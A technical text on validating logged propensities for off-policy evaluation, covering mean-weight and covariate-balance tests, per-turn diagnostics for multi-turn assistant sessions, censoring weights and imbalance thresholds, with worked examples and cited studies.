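The test in the second-to-last row includes the others as special cases. It becomes the arithmetic mean test when the covariate is the recorded propensity q(a | h), and the mean weight test when the covariate is the candidate's probability c(a | h) and the results are summed over all actions. The bias formula has the same form, with c(a | h) · m(h, a) as the covariate. The covariates that matter most are therefore those that predict the outcome or the candidate's choices. An operator can also fit a model of the outcome on a separate part of the log and use its prediction, multiplied by the candidate's probability, as another covariate.

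This is the covariate balance check from epidemiology, except that epidemiologists usually divide by the sum of the weights in each group and compare the resulting averages. In the example with timeouts, dividing this way would hide the fault, because long requests would make up 0.7/1.4 = 50% of the first model's weight and 0.3/0.6 = 50% of the second's. This rarely matters to epidemiologists because they usually estimate propensities with a logistic regression that has an intercept, which automatically passes the arithmetic mean test on the data used to fit it. Recorded propensities are not guaranteed to pass, so the operator should check the sum of the weights for each action as well as the covariate averages.

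London and Joachims designed the test by action to find filters that block some of the system's choices. Suppose a router picks one of four models with equal probability, but a filter rules out the fourth for 20% of requests, and the other three share those requests equally. The mean is 0.8 for the fourth model and about 1.07 for each of the others. For a candidate that chooses uniformly, the mean is exactly 1 because it averages these four values.

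They compared the two tests on synthetic logs with ten actions and 100,000 entries. When they made the rarest action impossible in some of the entries, both tests detected the problem almost every time until the affected share fell to about 10%. The test by action was slightly more sensitive, but it also raised more false alarms, and these increased with the number of actions because each action is another chance for one. None of these tests detects a hidden cause of both action and outcome if the recorded frequencies are right, as *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) explains.

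### The mean weight in 103 million ads

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, tried the mean weight on a log of over 103 million ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each ad had one to six product slots. The system scored every available product and filled the slots one at a time, choosing among the remaining products with probabilities proportional to their scores. An ad's propensity is the probabilities for its slots multiplied together. The researchers thought the arithmetic and harmonic tests couldn't be used because the set of available products changed from ad to ad. Criteo kept only 10% of the ads that nobody clicked, so each one kept counts ten times in the averages.

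The candidates were mixtures. With probability ε they arranged the products completely at random, and otherwise they did the same as the logging system. If u is the probability of the logged arrangement under random choice, the weight ratio is

(1 − ε) + ε · u / q.

The mean weight of a mixture is therefore 1 − ε · (1 − M), where M is the mean weight of the fully random candidate. For five slots and ε = 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.373), or about 0.69, in line with the reported 0.686. So the mixtures add no evidence beyond that from the fully random candidate, whose results were as follows.

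| Slots | Ads in the log (millions) | Largest value of 1/propensity | Mean weight, with 99% interval | Interval includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3 | 540,000 | 0.982 ± 0.012 | no |
| 2 | 35.5 | 340 million | 0.931 ± 0.048 | no |
| 3 | 22.7 | 32 billion | 0.860 ± 0.090 | no |
| 4 | 6.9 | 9.8 trillion | 0.877 ± 0.389 | yes |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 trillion | 0.373 ± 0.115 | no |
| 6 | 14.0 | 2,300 trillion | 0.506 ± 0.066 | no |

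Lefortier and colleagues attribute these results to variance, although five of the six intervals, taken at face value, indicate a problem with the log. The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the average of the weights is roughly normally distributed, which is unlikely when some values of 1/propensity are far larger than the number of ads.

A smaller example shows why the mean tends to come out too low. Suppose the logging system takes one of two actions with a probability of one in a million, while the candidate takes it half the time. A log of 100,000 entries has a 90% chance of not containing that action. Every weight ratio is then the same, about 0.5, so the mean is about 0.5 and the interval has no width. If the action occurs once, its ratio is 500,000 and the mean jumps to 5.5. The mean is 1 on average over many logs, but most logs give a value well below 1. In those logs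 the interval is also too narrow, because its width is calculated from entries that don't include the huge ratios.

This can plausibly explain even the one-slot result, where the mean is only 0.018 too low. The average covers about 203 million ads after correction for the discarded ones. One unclicked ad with the largest value of 1/propensity and ten available products would add about 0.003 to the mean, so about seven more such ads would make up the shortfall.

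London and Joachims later proved that if the logging system cannot take some actions, the mean weight of a uniformly random candidate equals the average share of actions the system can take. A mean weight of 0.373 could also mean, then, that only 37% of the arrangements were possible. Lefortier and colleagues state that their system could produce every arrangement, but this cannot be confirmed from the mean weight alone, because missing actions and extreme weights both push it below 1.

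An operator can separate the two explanations by leaving out rare actions. Setting the weight ratio to zero wherever the recorded propensity is below 0.01 keeps every ratio at or below 100. The mean ratio should then equal the candidate's average probability of taking one of the remaining actions. In a large log, variance can no longer explain a mean clearly below that value, so the propensities must be wrong. The calculation requires the probabilities of all available actions, including those not taken.

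The problem also affected the estimated click rates. For five slots, the fully random candidate's rate was 59 clicks per 10,000 ads with the plain average and 157 after dividing by the sum of the weights. The logging system's own rate was 126, so random arrangements looked much worse under the first formula and better under the second. Lefortier and colleagues used only the one-slot ads in the rest of their study. On a third of those, the random candidate's mean weight was 0.983 ± 0.021. This interval includes 1 only because the smaller sample made it wider.

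### When the propensities are estimates

*The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) uses covariate balance to check propensities estimated from a log that did not record them. The log contains 10.3 million impressions of ten ads in mobile apps. An auction chose each ad at random, with a probability proportional to the advertiser's bid times a quality score. The researchers estimated the propensities because the platform might have departed from this rule in practice.

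For each ad, the researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict when the ad would appear, based on features such as the province, the app, the time and the type of phone. They divided the log into five parts and predicted each part with models trained on the other four, so that no entry influenced its own propensity. They set the propensity to zero for ads that could not compete for an impression, and rescaled the remaining propensities to add up to 1.

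They then measured the imbalance of each covariate for each ad as

|weighted mean for the ad − mean for all eligible impressions| / standard deviation,

where the weights are inverse propensities and the eligible impressions are those in which the ad could have appeared. For each covariate they reported the worst of the ten ads and set a limit of 0.20. Before weighting, several covariates exceeded it, most notably the hour of the day. After weighting, none did.

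The result supports their propensities, but less strongly than it might seem. The propensity models used the same kinds of features that the researchers later checked, and weighting balances such features most easily. Checking combinations of features, such as the hour within each province, would have been a harder test. Comparing each ad with all eligible impressions also understates the differences between ads. If one ad is 0.19 standard deviations above the average and another is 0.19 below it, they differ by 0.38. The mean hour can also hide differences in timing. It is the same for an ad that always appears at noon as for one that appears half the time at 1:00 and half at 23:00. A separate covariate for each part of the day would show the difference.

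A balance check works best alongside a comparison of predicted and actual frequencies like Saco's. Shimoni, Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition*, ran both on the records of 121,915 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Their first propensity model left several of the 263 covariates unbalanced, and its predicted probabilities did not match the actual treatment rates. Adjusting the probabilities to match those rates also improved the balance of most covariates. They argue that balance in the whole sample is unlikely to carry over to subgroups unless the probabilities match the actual rates.

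Weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) replaced the exact propensities in a simulation with estimates that had a correlation of at most 0.30 with the true values. Plain weighted estimates became 1.9 to 4.9 times worse, while estimates that also used a model of the outcome hardly changed. The effective sample size was not a reliable sign of this error. If a model predicts nearly the same propensity for everyone, the weights are nearly equal and the effective sample size is high, even where the true propensities are extreme. In one of the three families of simulated data, choosing which estimates to trust by their effective sample size favoured the less reliable ones.

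### Regenerating free-text replies

Categories of free-text replies usually have no recorded propensity either. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* sorted an assistant's replies by the tool used and by style, and trained classifiers to predict both. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for styles. Again, these gaps were not visible in the weights, as at most 0.29% of them were above the study's limit of 50.

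If the logging system still exists, the operator can run it again on a sample of the logged histories. This is the replay method described earlier, with the logging system in place of the candidate. Williams and colleagues did this when they ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A single classifier should label both the logged and the regenerated replies, and its input should not show which are which. The operator then compares how often each category appears in the two sets of replies within groups of similar histories, such as plain and borderline requests or short and long conversations.

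Let g(k | h) be the probability that the rerun system gives a reply of category k. In any group of histories, the expected difference between the logged and the regenerated frequency is the average of

b(k | h) − g(k | h).

Both sides of the comparison use the same histories, so a difference in the mix of users cannot cause a gap. The users' reactions cannot cause one either, because they come after the reply. A gap too large to be due to chance means the rerun differs from the process that produced the logged replies.

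The pattern across groups helps identify the cause. Suppose the rerun system refuses 20% of plain requests and 60% of borderline ones, and the log contains equal numbers of each.

| What happened when the logs were recorded | Plain requests refused | Borderline requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as in the rerun | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| A temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 | 6% | 69% | 38% |
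| A filter replaced a fifth of answers with refusals | 36% | 68% | 52% |
| The system wrote two drafts and refused only if both did | 4% | 36% | 20% |

The second row assumes that a single token decides whether the system refuses. The lower temperature makes rare refusals rarer and common ones more common, so the overall rate barely changes and the error shows up only in the comparison within groups. A filter that blocks answers can only increase refusals. If the rerun lacks documents or earlier turns that the original system had, the gap may be in either direction, but it should appear only in conversations that had them. The operator can test a suspected cause by adding it to the rerun, for example by passing the new replies through the filter, and checking whether the gap closes.

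The gap also measures how wrong the weights would be if the operator took the propensities from the reruns. With the filter, the test by action gives 0.36/0.2 = 1.8 for refusals of plain requests and 0.68/0.6 = 1.13 for refusals of borderline ones, so the weights of the refused plain requests would be 80% too large.

With 2,000 borderline requests and one new reply to each, the gap of eight percentage points has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Rerunning the same histories more times helps little, because each history still has only one logged reply. Even unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error by only about 31%, while doubling the number of histories would reduce it by 29%. If the classifier's error rates are the same in both sets, its mistakes shrink a real gap but do not create one. For example, if it recognises 90% of refusals and mislabels 10% of answers as refusals, a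 true gap of eight points shrinks to 6.4.

Matching frequencies say nothing about differences within a category, such as the mix of curt and courteous refusals.

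## Checking balance across the turns of a session

When sessions have several turns, the operator has to check balance at each turn among sessions with the same earlier actions. A small example shows what goes wrong otherwise.

### Differences caused by earlier actions

Suppose an assistant refuses the first request of a session with probability 0.5. The user is frustrated with probability 0.6 after a refusal and 0.2 after an answer. At the second turn, the assistant refuses with probability 0.8 if it refused before and 0.2 if it answered, whether or not the user is frustrated. On average, 1,000 sessions divide as follows.

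| First action | Refused at turn 2 | Frustrated among them | Answered at turn 2 | Frustrated among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (500 sessions) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Answered (500 sessions) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Either | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

Mood does not influence either action, so there is no confounding to correct. But 60% of the users who got two refusals are frustrated, compared with 20% of those who got two answers. The first refusal causes this gap. In their work on time-varying treatments, Li and colleagues therefore set the balance target for a later covariate to its distribution under the earlier treatments. Here the target is 60% frustrated for sessions that began with a refusal and 20% for sessions that began with an answer.

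Pooling all sessions at turn 2 is also misleading. It gives 52% against 28%, because most sessions with a refusal at turn 2 also had one at turn 1. The comparison has to be among sessions with the same earlier actions, which share a row of the table, and within each row there is no difference.

### Jackson's three diagnostics

The assistant in the example works like the imaginary trial that Jackson (2015) starts from in *A general framework for diagnosing confounding of time-varying and other joint exposures*. At every visit, the trial assigns treatment at random, with probabilities that may depend on a patient's earlier treatments but on nothing else. The trial has no confounding, because the analysis compares whole courses of treatment and so accounts for earlier treatments. Covariates are balanced among patients with the same earlier treatments, though not necessarily among all patients.

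Jackson's diagnostics measure how far real data depart from it. Aₜ is the action at turn t, pastₜ is the set of actions before it, and xₖ is a covariate measured just before the action at turn k. The symbols a and a′ stand for two possible actions.

Diagnostic 1 measures the imbalance before weighting:

E[xₖ | Aₜ = a, pastₜ] − E[xₖ | Aₜ = a′, pastₜ], for k ≤ t.

It is zero in the example. Suppose instead that the user's mood affects whether the assistant refuses at turn 2. After a refusal, the assistant refuses again with probability 0.9 if the user is frustrated and 0.65 if the user is calm. After an answer, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.15. The overall refusal rates are still 0.8 after a refusal and 0.2 after an answer. Among sessions that began with a refusal, frustrated users now make up 67.5% of those refused again and 30% of those answered, a difference of 0.375. Among sessions that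 began with an answer, the shares are 40% and 15%, a difference of 0.25.

Diagnostic 2 measures how later covariates depend on earlier actions:

Eᵥ[xₖ | Aₜ = a, pastₜ] − Eᵥ[xₖ | Aₜ = a′, pastₜ], for k > t.

Here Eᵥ is an average in which each session has the weight

vₜ = P(Aₜ | pastₜ) / P(Aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is the full history. The weight removes differences that already existed when the system acted. In the example v₁ is 1, and the effect of the first action on frustration is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A large value is not a fault in the weights. It warns the analyst not to hold frustration constant when comparing outcomes, just as with depressive symptoms in the antidepressant example. Jackson also gives a version that compares people with similar propensities instead of weighting them.

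In medical data, this kind of difference may come from an unmeasured cause of both the treatment and the later covariate. An operator who drew the actions at random and recorded their probabilities correctly can rule this out.

Diagnostic 3 measures the imbalance left after weighting. It has the same form as Diagnostic 1, but weights each session by the cumulative weight v₁ × v₂ × … × vₜ. When mood matters at turn 2, the 270 frustrated users who got two refusals each have a weight of 0.8/0.9 and together count as 240, while the 130 calm ones each have a weight of 0.8/0.65 and together count as 160. Among users who got an answer after a refusal, the 30 frustrated ones count as 60 and the 70 calm ones as 40. Frustrated users make up 60% of both weighted groups, so the weights have balanced mood between them.

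### What truncating the weights does

Jackson tried the diagnostics on simulated records of 100,000 people at three time points, with five yes-or-no covariates. Treatment was random at the first time point and afterwards depended on earlier treatments and the covariates. Treatment affected only two of the covariates, L and M.

Diagnostic 1 showed no imbalance at the first time point. The other two time points had similar patterns, with the most recent covariates the least balanced. Diagnostic 2 correctly identified L and M, with a strong association for L and a weaker one in the opposite direction for M. With correct weights, Diagnostic 3 showed no remaining imbalance.

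Jackson then introduced faults. He estimated one set of weights with a treatment model that left out older covariates and interactions between covariates. In another version of the data, treatment was almost impossible (one chance in ten million) for people with a certain combination of L and another covariate. He also truncated the weights in that version, replacing every weight beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile, which analysts do to stop a few records from dominating the estimate. Truncation at the 10th and 90th percentiles left noticeable imbalances, while truncation at the 1st and 99th percentiles and the faulty treatment model each left smaller ones. Because Jackson truncated weights only in the data with near-impossible treatment, the simulation does not isolate the effect of truncation.

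In the two-turn example, when mood matters, the largest weight is 2, for the 30 sessions (3%) in which a frustrated user got an answer after a refusal. The next largest is 1.33. If the operator lowers the largest weight to 1.33, these 30 sessions count as 40 instead of 60. After weighting, frustrated users then make up 50% of the users who got an answer after a refusal, but still 60% of those who got a second refusal.

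Jackson did not simulate an outcome, so we can't tell from his results how much bias the remaining imbalance would cause. Adenyo, Guertin and colleagues (2024) did simulate one in *Evaluation and comparison of covariate balance metrics in studies with time-dependent confounding*, which mainly compares ways of measuring imbalance. Their basic scenario had two time points, six covariates and 1,000 datasets of 10,000 people. The table shows the average standardised mean difference for the covariates measured just before each treatment. The standardised mean difference is the difference between the groups' means divided by the covariate's pooled standard deviation.

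| Weights | First treatment | Second treatment | Average error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Full product | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| First factor left out | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| First factor truncated at the 90th percentile | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Second factor truncated at the 90th percentile | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The imbalance appears at the time point with the faulty weight, so checking balance at every turn also helps locate an error. Truncation removed most of the bias in this simulation, even though it left a standardised difference of about 0.1. How much bias a given imbalance causes depends on how strongly the covariate affects the outcome.

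### Pooling sessions with different pasts

The number of comparisons grows quickly when each must stay within a single action history. With two possible actions, there are two histories at turn 2 and 512 at turn 10. Jackson suggests averaging over histories when each contains few people. The devMSMs package does this by weighting each history's difference by its share of the people. It flags and drops histories with only one person or none. Differences of opposite sign can cancel in such an average, so it helps to check the largest histories separately.

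Adenyo and colleagues take another route and change the weights. The weights in Diagnostic 3 are stabilised weights, which means that their numerator is an action probability that ignores the covariates. This makes them less variable than plain inverse propensities. The numerator can take either of two forms:

history-conditional: the product over turns of P(Aₜ | pastₜ) / P(Aₜ | hₜ)

marginal: the product over turns of P(Aₜ) / P(Aₜ | hₜ).

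History-conditional weights do not remove the link between earlier and later actions. In the original example, where mood has no influence, the weights all equal 1, so the pooled comparison still gives 0.52 against 0.28, which is a false alarm.

Marginal weights remove the link. The assistant refuses half of all requests at turn 2, so sessions in which it repeated its first action have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and sessions in which it switched have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 400 sessions with two refusals count as 250, and so do the 100 sessions with an answer followed by a refusal. Frustrated users make up 60% of one group and 20% of the other, so they make up 40% of the weighted total. The share is also 40% for sessions with an answer at turn 2, so the pooled comparison is now 0.4 against 0.4.

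Adenyo and colleagues recommend marginal weights for checking balance. In their study of 32,690 people in Quebec who had started taking statins, they used marginal weights for the check and history-conditional weights for the estimate. Both kinds of weight have the same denominator, which is the part that can be wrong. History-conditional weights usually vary less, and in the example they give an effective sample size of 1,000, compared with 640 for marginal weights. In the first three months of the Quebec study, too few participants were off the drug to check balance (0%, 0.3% and 6.3%), so the researchers checked it only from the fourth month onwards.

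A balance check at turn t can use the product of the weights up to that turn, as Jackson does, or the product for the whole session. Adenyo and colleagues prefer the whole product because the final estimate uses it. Correct weights balance the covariates in expectation with either product. The shorter product is better for finding errors because it is less noisy and mistakes at later turns cannot affect it.

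Jackson's R package *confoundr* (2019) calculates all three diagnostics. Another, *cobalt*, pools the histories and treats earlier treatments as additional covariates. Greifer (2026), in *Using cobalt with Longitudinal Treatments*, describes cobalt's conditions as weaker than Jackson's. An analyst can make the pooled check stricter by adding products of covariates and earlier actions, such as "frustrated and refused before".

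In Greifer's example of 7,500 people and three treatments, weighting reduced the largest standardised difference from 0.87 to 0.07. It also reduced the effective sample size of the group that received the first treatment from 4,194 to 899.

### Why candidate weights fail the medical check

The candidate's weight ratios correctly left the types of request unbalanced in the ten log entries. The same happens in a session when a candidate responds to the user's mood.

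Suppose the logging system is the original assistant, which ignores mood. The candidate refuses at turn 1 with probability 0.8. At turn 2, it refuses frustrated users with probability 0.4 and calm users with probability 0.8, regardless of what it did at turn 1. After correct weighting, among sessions that began with a refusal, frustrated users make up 43% of those refused again and 82% of those answered. Correct weights should produce this difference, but Diagnostic 3 would report it as a large imbalance.

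The check therefore needs a quantity that stays the same whatever the candidate does. Let rₜ be the weight ratio at turn t and Wₜ₋₁ the cumulative weight up to the previous turn, with W₀ = 1. As before, b is the logging system's true probability of an action and c is the candidate's. For any history h, the average of rₜ − 1 over the logging system's possible actions is

Σ b(a | h) · (c(a | h) / b(a | h) − 1) = Σ c(a | h) − Σ b(a | h) = 1 − 1 = 0.

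Once the history is known, Wₜ₋₁ is fixed, because it depends only on earlier turns. So is any covariate x(hₜ). Multiplying by them leaves the average at zero within each history, and therefore also over all histories:

E[Wₜ₋₁ · (rₜ − 1) · x(hₜ)] = 0.

Since Wₜ₋₁ · rₜ is Wₜ, this is the same as E[Wₜ · x(hₜ)] = E[Wₜ₋₁ · x(hₜ)]. Including the ratio for turn t should not change the weighted average of any feature of the history. At turn 1, this is the check on covariate averages described earlier for separate decisions.

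The next table applies the identity to the 1,000 sessions at turn 2. W₁ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after a refusal and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after an answer. One pair of columns is for the assistant that ignores mood, whose recorded propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 are correct. The other pair is for the assistant that refuses frustrated users more often. Its log still contains 0.8 and 0.2 because the operator estimated the propensities with a model that uses only the previous action.

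| First action, mood, second action | W₁ | r₂ | W₁ · (r₂ − 1) | Sessions if mood is irrelevant | Sum | Sessions if mood matters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused, frustrated, refused | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 240 | −192 | 270 | −216 |
| refused, frustrated, answered | 1.6 | 3 | 3.2 | 60 | 192 | 30 | 96 |
| answered, frustrated, refused | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 40 | 16 |
| answered, frustrated, answered | 0.4 | 0.75 | −0.1 | 80 | −8 | 60 | −6 |
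| refused, calm, refused | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| refused, calm, answered | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| answered, calm, refused | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 | 80 | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| answered, calm, answered | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.3 | 320 | −96 | 340 | −102 |
| All frustrated users | | | | 400 | 0 | 400 | −110 |
| All calm users | | | | 600 | 0 | 600 | −30 |

With correct propensities, the sums cancel for both moods, even though the candidate treats frustrated and calm users very differently. With wrong propensities, the average over all 1,000 sessions is −0.11 for "frustrated" and −0.03 for "calm".

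These figures also give the bias in the estimate. Suppose 80% of frustrated users and 30% of calm ones give up, whatever the assistant does at turn 2. With the candidate, 52% of users would be frustrated, so the true rate of giving up would be 56%. The error in the estimate is −0.11 × 0.8 − 0.03 × 0.3, or about −9.7 percentage points, so the estimate is 46.3%. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises it to 53.8%, which is still too low. A prediction of the outcome from the history is therefore a good covariate, as it was for separate decisions.

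### Testing each action at each turn

The rows for calm users who had a refusal at turn 1 contribute nothing in either case, even though their recorded propensity of 0.8 is wrong when mood matters. The candidate's probability happens to equal the recorded one, so every ratio is 1. The routing example had the same problem, and the remedy is again to test each action separately. Write 1[Aₜ = a] for a variable that is 1 if the system took action a and 0 otherwise, and q for the recorded propensity. If the propensities are right,

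E[Wₜ₋₁ · (1[Aₜ = a] / q(a | hₜ) − 1) · x(hₜ)] = 0.

After any history h, the system takes action a with probability b(a | h), so the bracket has mean b(a | h)/q(a | h) − 1, which is zero when q = b.

For refusals in the table's faulty case, the result is +0.10 for "frustrated" and −0.10 for "calm". Calm users with a refusal at turn 1 account for −0.06 of the −0.10. The two results sum to zero, so a test without covariates would have missed the fault. With 1,000 sessions, the standard error for "frustrated" is about 0.015, so a result of +0.10 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

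Small propensities make the terms in this test large. Multiplying by q(a | hₜ), which is also a feature of the history, gives a steadier version:

E[Wₜ₋₁ · (1[Aₜ = a] − q(a | hₜ)) · x(hₜ)] = 0.

It also works in histories where action a is impossible, because both terms in the bracket are then zero. Like the arithmetic test, it needs the probabilities of actions not taken.

An error in an earlier propensity does not upset either test at a later turn. It changes Wₜ₋₁, but Wₜ₋₁ still depends only on the history. The mean of the final cumulative weight is less informative, because

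Wₙ − 1 = W₀ · (r₁ − 1) + W₁ · (r₂ − 1) + … + Wₙ₋₁ · (rₙ − 1).

Its distance from 1 is the sum of the results at all the turns, so errors at different turns can cancel.

The operator could leave Wₜ₋₁ out and count every session equally. The test would still be valid, and usually less noisy. But keeping the weight concentrates the test on histories that would be common under the candidate, where errors distort the estimate most. It makes sense to run both versions if resources allow.

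Some methods build balance into the weights. Yiu and Su (2018), in *Joint calibrated estimation of inverse probability of treatment and censoring weights*, start with ordinary estimated weights and adjust them until the chosen covariates are no longer associated with treatment or dropout in the weighted sample. Ke, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios*, describe several other such methods. Adjusting for chance imbalances can make an estimate more precise, as Yiu and Su found in simulations. But weights adjusted in this way pass the balance check by construction, so a real test has to use covariates left out of the adjustment or sessions that the operator set aside beforehand.

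### Sessions that users abandon

Many sessions stop early, and how to handle them depends on whether the operator still knows the outcome. If the outcome is whether the user gives up, the operator knows it when the user leaves. Such a session needs no correction, because leaving is a user reaction, and the probabilities of user reactions cancel from the cumulative weight.

Jackson makes a related point about patients who die during a study. If we reweight the survivors to represent the patients who died, we estimate what would happen if nobody died, which is rarely of interest. Similarly, reweighting the users who stay in a session would estimate how the assistant would behave if nobody could leave.

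Abandoned sessions affect how the operator should read the weights. Suppose 20% of users leave after a refusal at turn 1 and 5% leave after an answer. Under the logging system, 87.5% of sessions reach turn 2. Under the candidate, which refuses more often, 83% would. The average of W₁ among the logged sessions that reach turn 2 is then 0.83/0.875 = 0.95. This average is below 1 because the candidate loses more users, not because the weights are wrong. The tests at turn 2 are unaffected because they compare the weights just before and just after the action, in the same sessions. Sessions that have already ended contribute zero.

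Deleting short sessions, however, causes a real error. If the logging software discards every session with only one turn, refusals make up 45.7% of the remaining actions at turn 1 instead of 50%. The test by action, without a covariate, then gives −0.09 for refusals and +0.09 for answers. The recorded propensities were correct, but the log no longer contains a fair sample of what followed each action.

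Sometimes the outcome is missing, for example because the user ignored a survey or the logging period ended in the middle of a session. Epidemiologists call this censoring and handle it with an additional weight. Let g be the probability that the outcome is available, given the history and the actions. Each session with a known outcome gets a censoring weight of 1/g, and the others get zero.

Suppose the outcome is a survey answer, and 20% of frustrated users and 50% of calm ones respond. In the 1,000 sessions, 80 of the 400 frustrated users and 300 of the 600 calm ones would answer. Frustrated users would then make up 21% of the responses, compared with 40% of the sessions. Weighting each frustrated user's response by 5 and each calm user's by 2 restores the original numbers. To evaluate a candidate, the operator multiplies these weights by the cumulative weight. If users can drop out of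 the record after any turn, the weight needs a factor for each turn at which they remained. Ke and colleagues give the full product.

An operator can record the assistant's propensities but not the user's probability of responding, so the censoring weight is always an estimate, even when the log is otherwise perfect. Weighting also assumes that, given the recorded history, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on its value. Yiu and Su warn that the resulting estimate may be badly biased if this assumption fails. For example, if the angriest users skip a survey and their anger never shows in the conversation, no balance check on the recorded covariates can reveal the bias.

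The check for censoring weights has the same form as the others. If K is 1 when the outcome is available and 0 when it is missing, then

E[W · (K/g − 1) · x] = 0,

where W is the cumulative weight of the session and x is any feature of the session that could influence whether the outcome is available.

Jackson (2019), in *Describing Selection Bias from Dependent Censoring*, treats dropout as a treatment and applies the same diagnostics to it. In his simulated trial of five schizophrenia drugs, 16 of the 237 patients still in one group dropped out after month six. Their average weight gain differed from that of the patients who stayed by 1.17 standard deviations before weighting and 0.54 after. Jackson lists an inflexible dropout model and a lack of overlap as possible reasons for imbalances that remain. Chance is another possible reason here, because there were only 16 dropouts and many comparisons.

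Greifer's package compares the people who remain, weighted, with everyone who could have dropped out, unweighted. In his example, 1,342 of the 7,500 people dropped out after the second treatment. Weighting reduced the largest difference from 0.20 to 0.06 but increased the difference in the share who had received the first treatment from 0.02 to 0.07. The treatment weights probably caused this increase, because 56% of the full sample had received that treatment and inverse-propensity weights bring the share to about half. The formula above avoids this side effect by applying the cumulative weight to both groups.

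### The procedure

1. For every turn, list the covariates that the system or the user could reveal before the action, such as the type of request, the number of earlier refusals and signs of frustration. Add a prediction of the outcome from a model fitted to other sessions, and products of the main covariates with the previous action.

2. Keep all sessions, including those with a single turn. Mark whether each one has a known outcome or a missing one.

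3. Before weighting, compare the covariates between actions at each turn, among sessions with the same earlier actions (Diagnostic 1). An imbalance here is not an error, but it shows which covariates the propensities have to take into account.

4. Run the test by action at turn 1. For each action and covariate, calculate the term inside the expectation for every session, then take the average and its standard error. If some users have several sessions, add up each user's terms first and calculate the standard error across users. Include a covariate that always equals 1, which tests the overall frequency of the action.

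5. Repeat this at each later turn, with the cumulative weight up to the previous turn. Use the steadier version if some propensities are very small.

6. If a turn fails, compare the results for different action histories to find where the error is largest. Correct the propensities, recalculate the weights from that turn onwards and test again on sessions that played no part in the correction.

7. Run the test with the candidate's weight ratios at every turn. After a clean result in steps 4 and 5, a failure here suggests that the candidate's probabilities do not add up to 1, that the candidate takes actions the logging system could not, or that a few extreme weights dominate the average.

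8. If outcomes are missing, estimate the probability that each one is available, check the censoring weights and multiply them by the cumulative weights.

9. After any truncation, run steps 7 and 8 again with the truncated weights. In the table above, limiting the ratio at turn 2 to a maximum of 2 lowers the mean weight from 1 to 0.84, even when every propensity is correct.

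## Deciding how much imbalance is too much

A balance check produces a list of differences, and none of them will be exactly zero, even if the weights are correct. The operator has to decide which differences are due to chance and which of the others are large enough to distort the estimate.

### Where the customary limits come from

Most analysts compare the standardised mean difference with a fixed limit. *Assessing Covariate Balance with Small Sample Sizes* (Hripcsak, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers most often choose 0.1 and sometimes 0.25. Slides from OHDSI, a network of health-data researchers, trace the 0.1 limit to papers from 2001 and 2007 (*small sample diagnostics 2024*, 2024). The value 0.2 has a longer history in psychology, where Cohen used 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for small, medium and large effects.

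If a covariate has a normal distribution with the same spread in two groups of equal size, a difference of 0.1 means that 7.7% of the two distributions does not overlap and that group membership explains 0.25% of the covariate's variance (Austin, 2009, *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*). These figures don't measure how wrong an estimate might be. Austin notes that researchers have not agreed on a limit for imbalance and that it probably depends on how well the covariate predicts the outcome.

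The same limit is also much looser for rare features than for common ones. If half of one group has a feature, a limit of 0.1 allows almost 55% in the other group. If 1% of one group has the feature, the limit allows 2.2% in the other, more than twice the share.

### What chance alone produces

When the true difference is zero, the standardised difference has a standard error of about

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

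where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. With weighted data, the effective sample sizes can take their place as an approximation.

| Effective sample size of each group | Standard error | Correct weights exceed 0.1 | A true difference of 0.2 appears as less than 0.1 | Smallest difference significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 62% of the time | 24% of the time | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 32% | 16% | 0.20 |
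| 1,000 | 0.045 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.088 |
| 50,000 | 0.006 | almost never | almost never | 0.012 |

With 50 effective records in each group, a limit of 0.1 on the standardised mean difference is little better than chance at telling balanced groups from imbalanced ones. A standardised difference of 0.012 is statistically significant when each group has 50,000 effective records, although for an evenly split covariate this is only 0.6 percentage points.

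Checking more covariates makes false alarms more likely. For J independent covariates and N records in two equal groups, Hripcsak and colleagues give the probability that at least one exceeds 0.1 by chance:

1 − (2Φ(√N / 20) − 1)^J,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 250 records, five covariates are enough to make this more than 90%. With 1,000 records, it takes 20.

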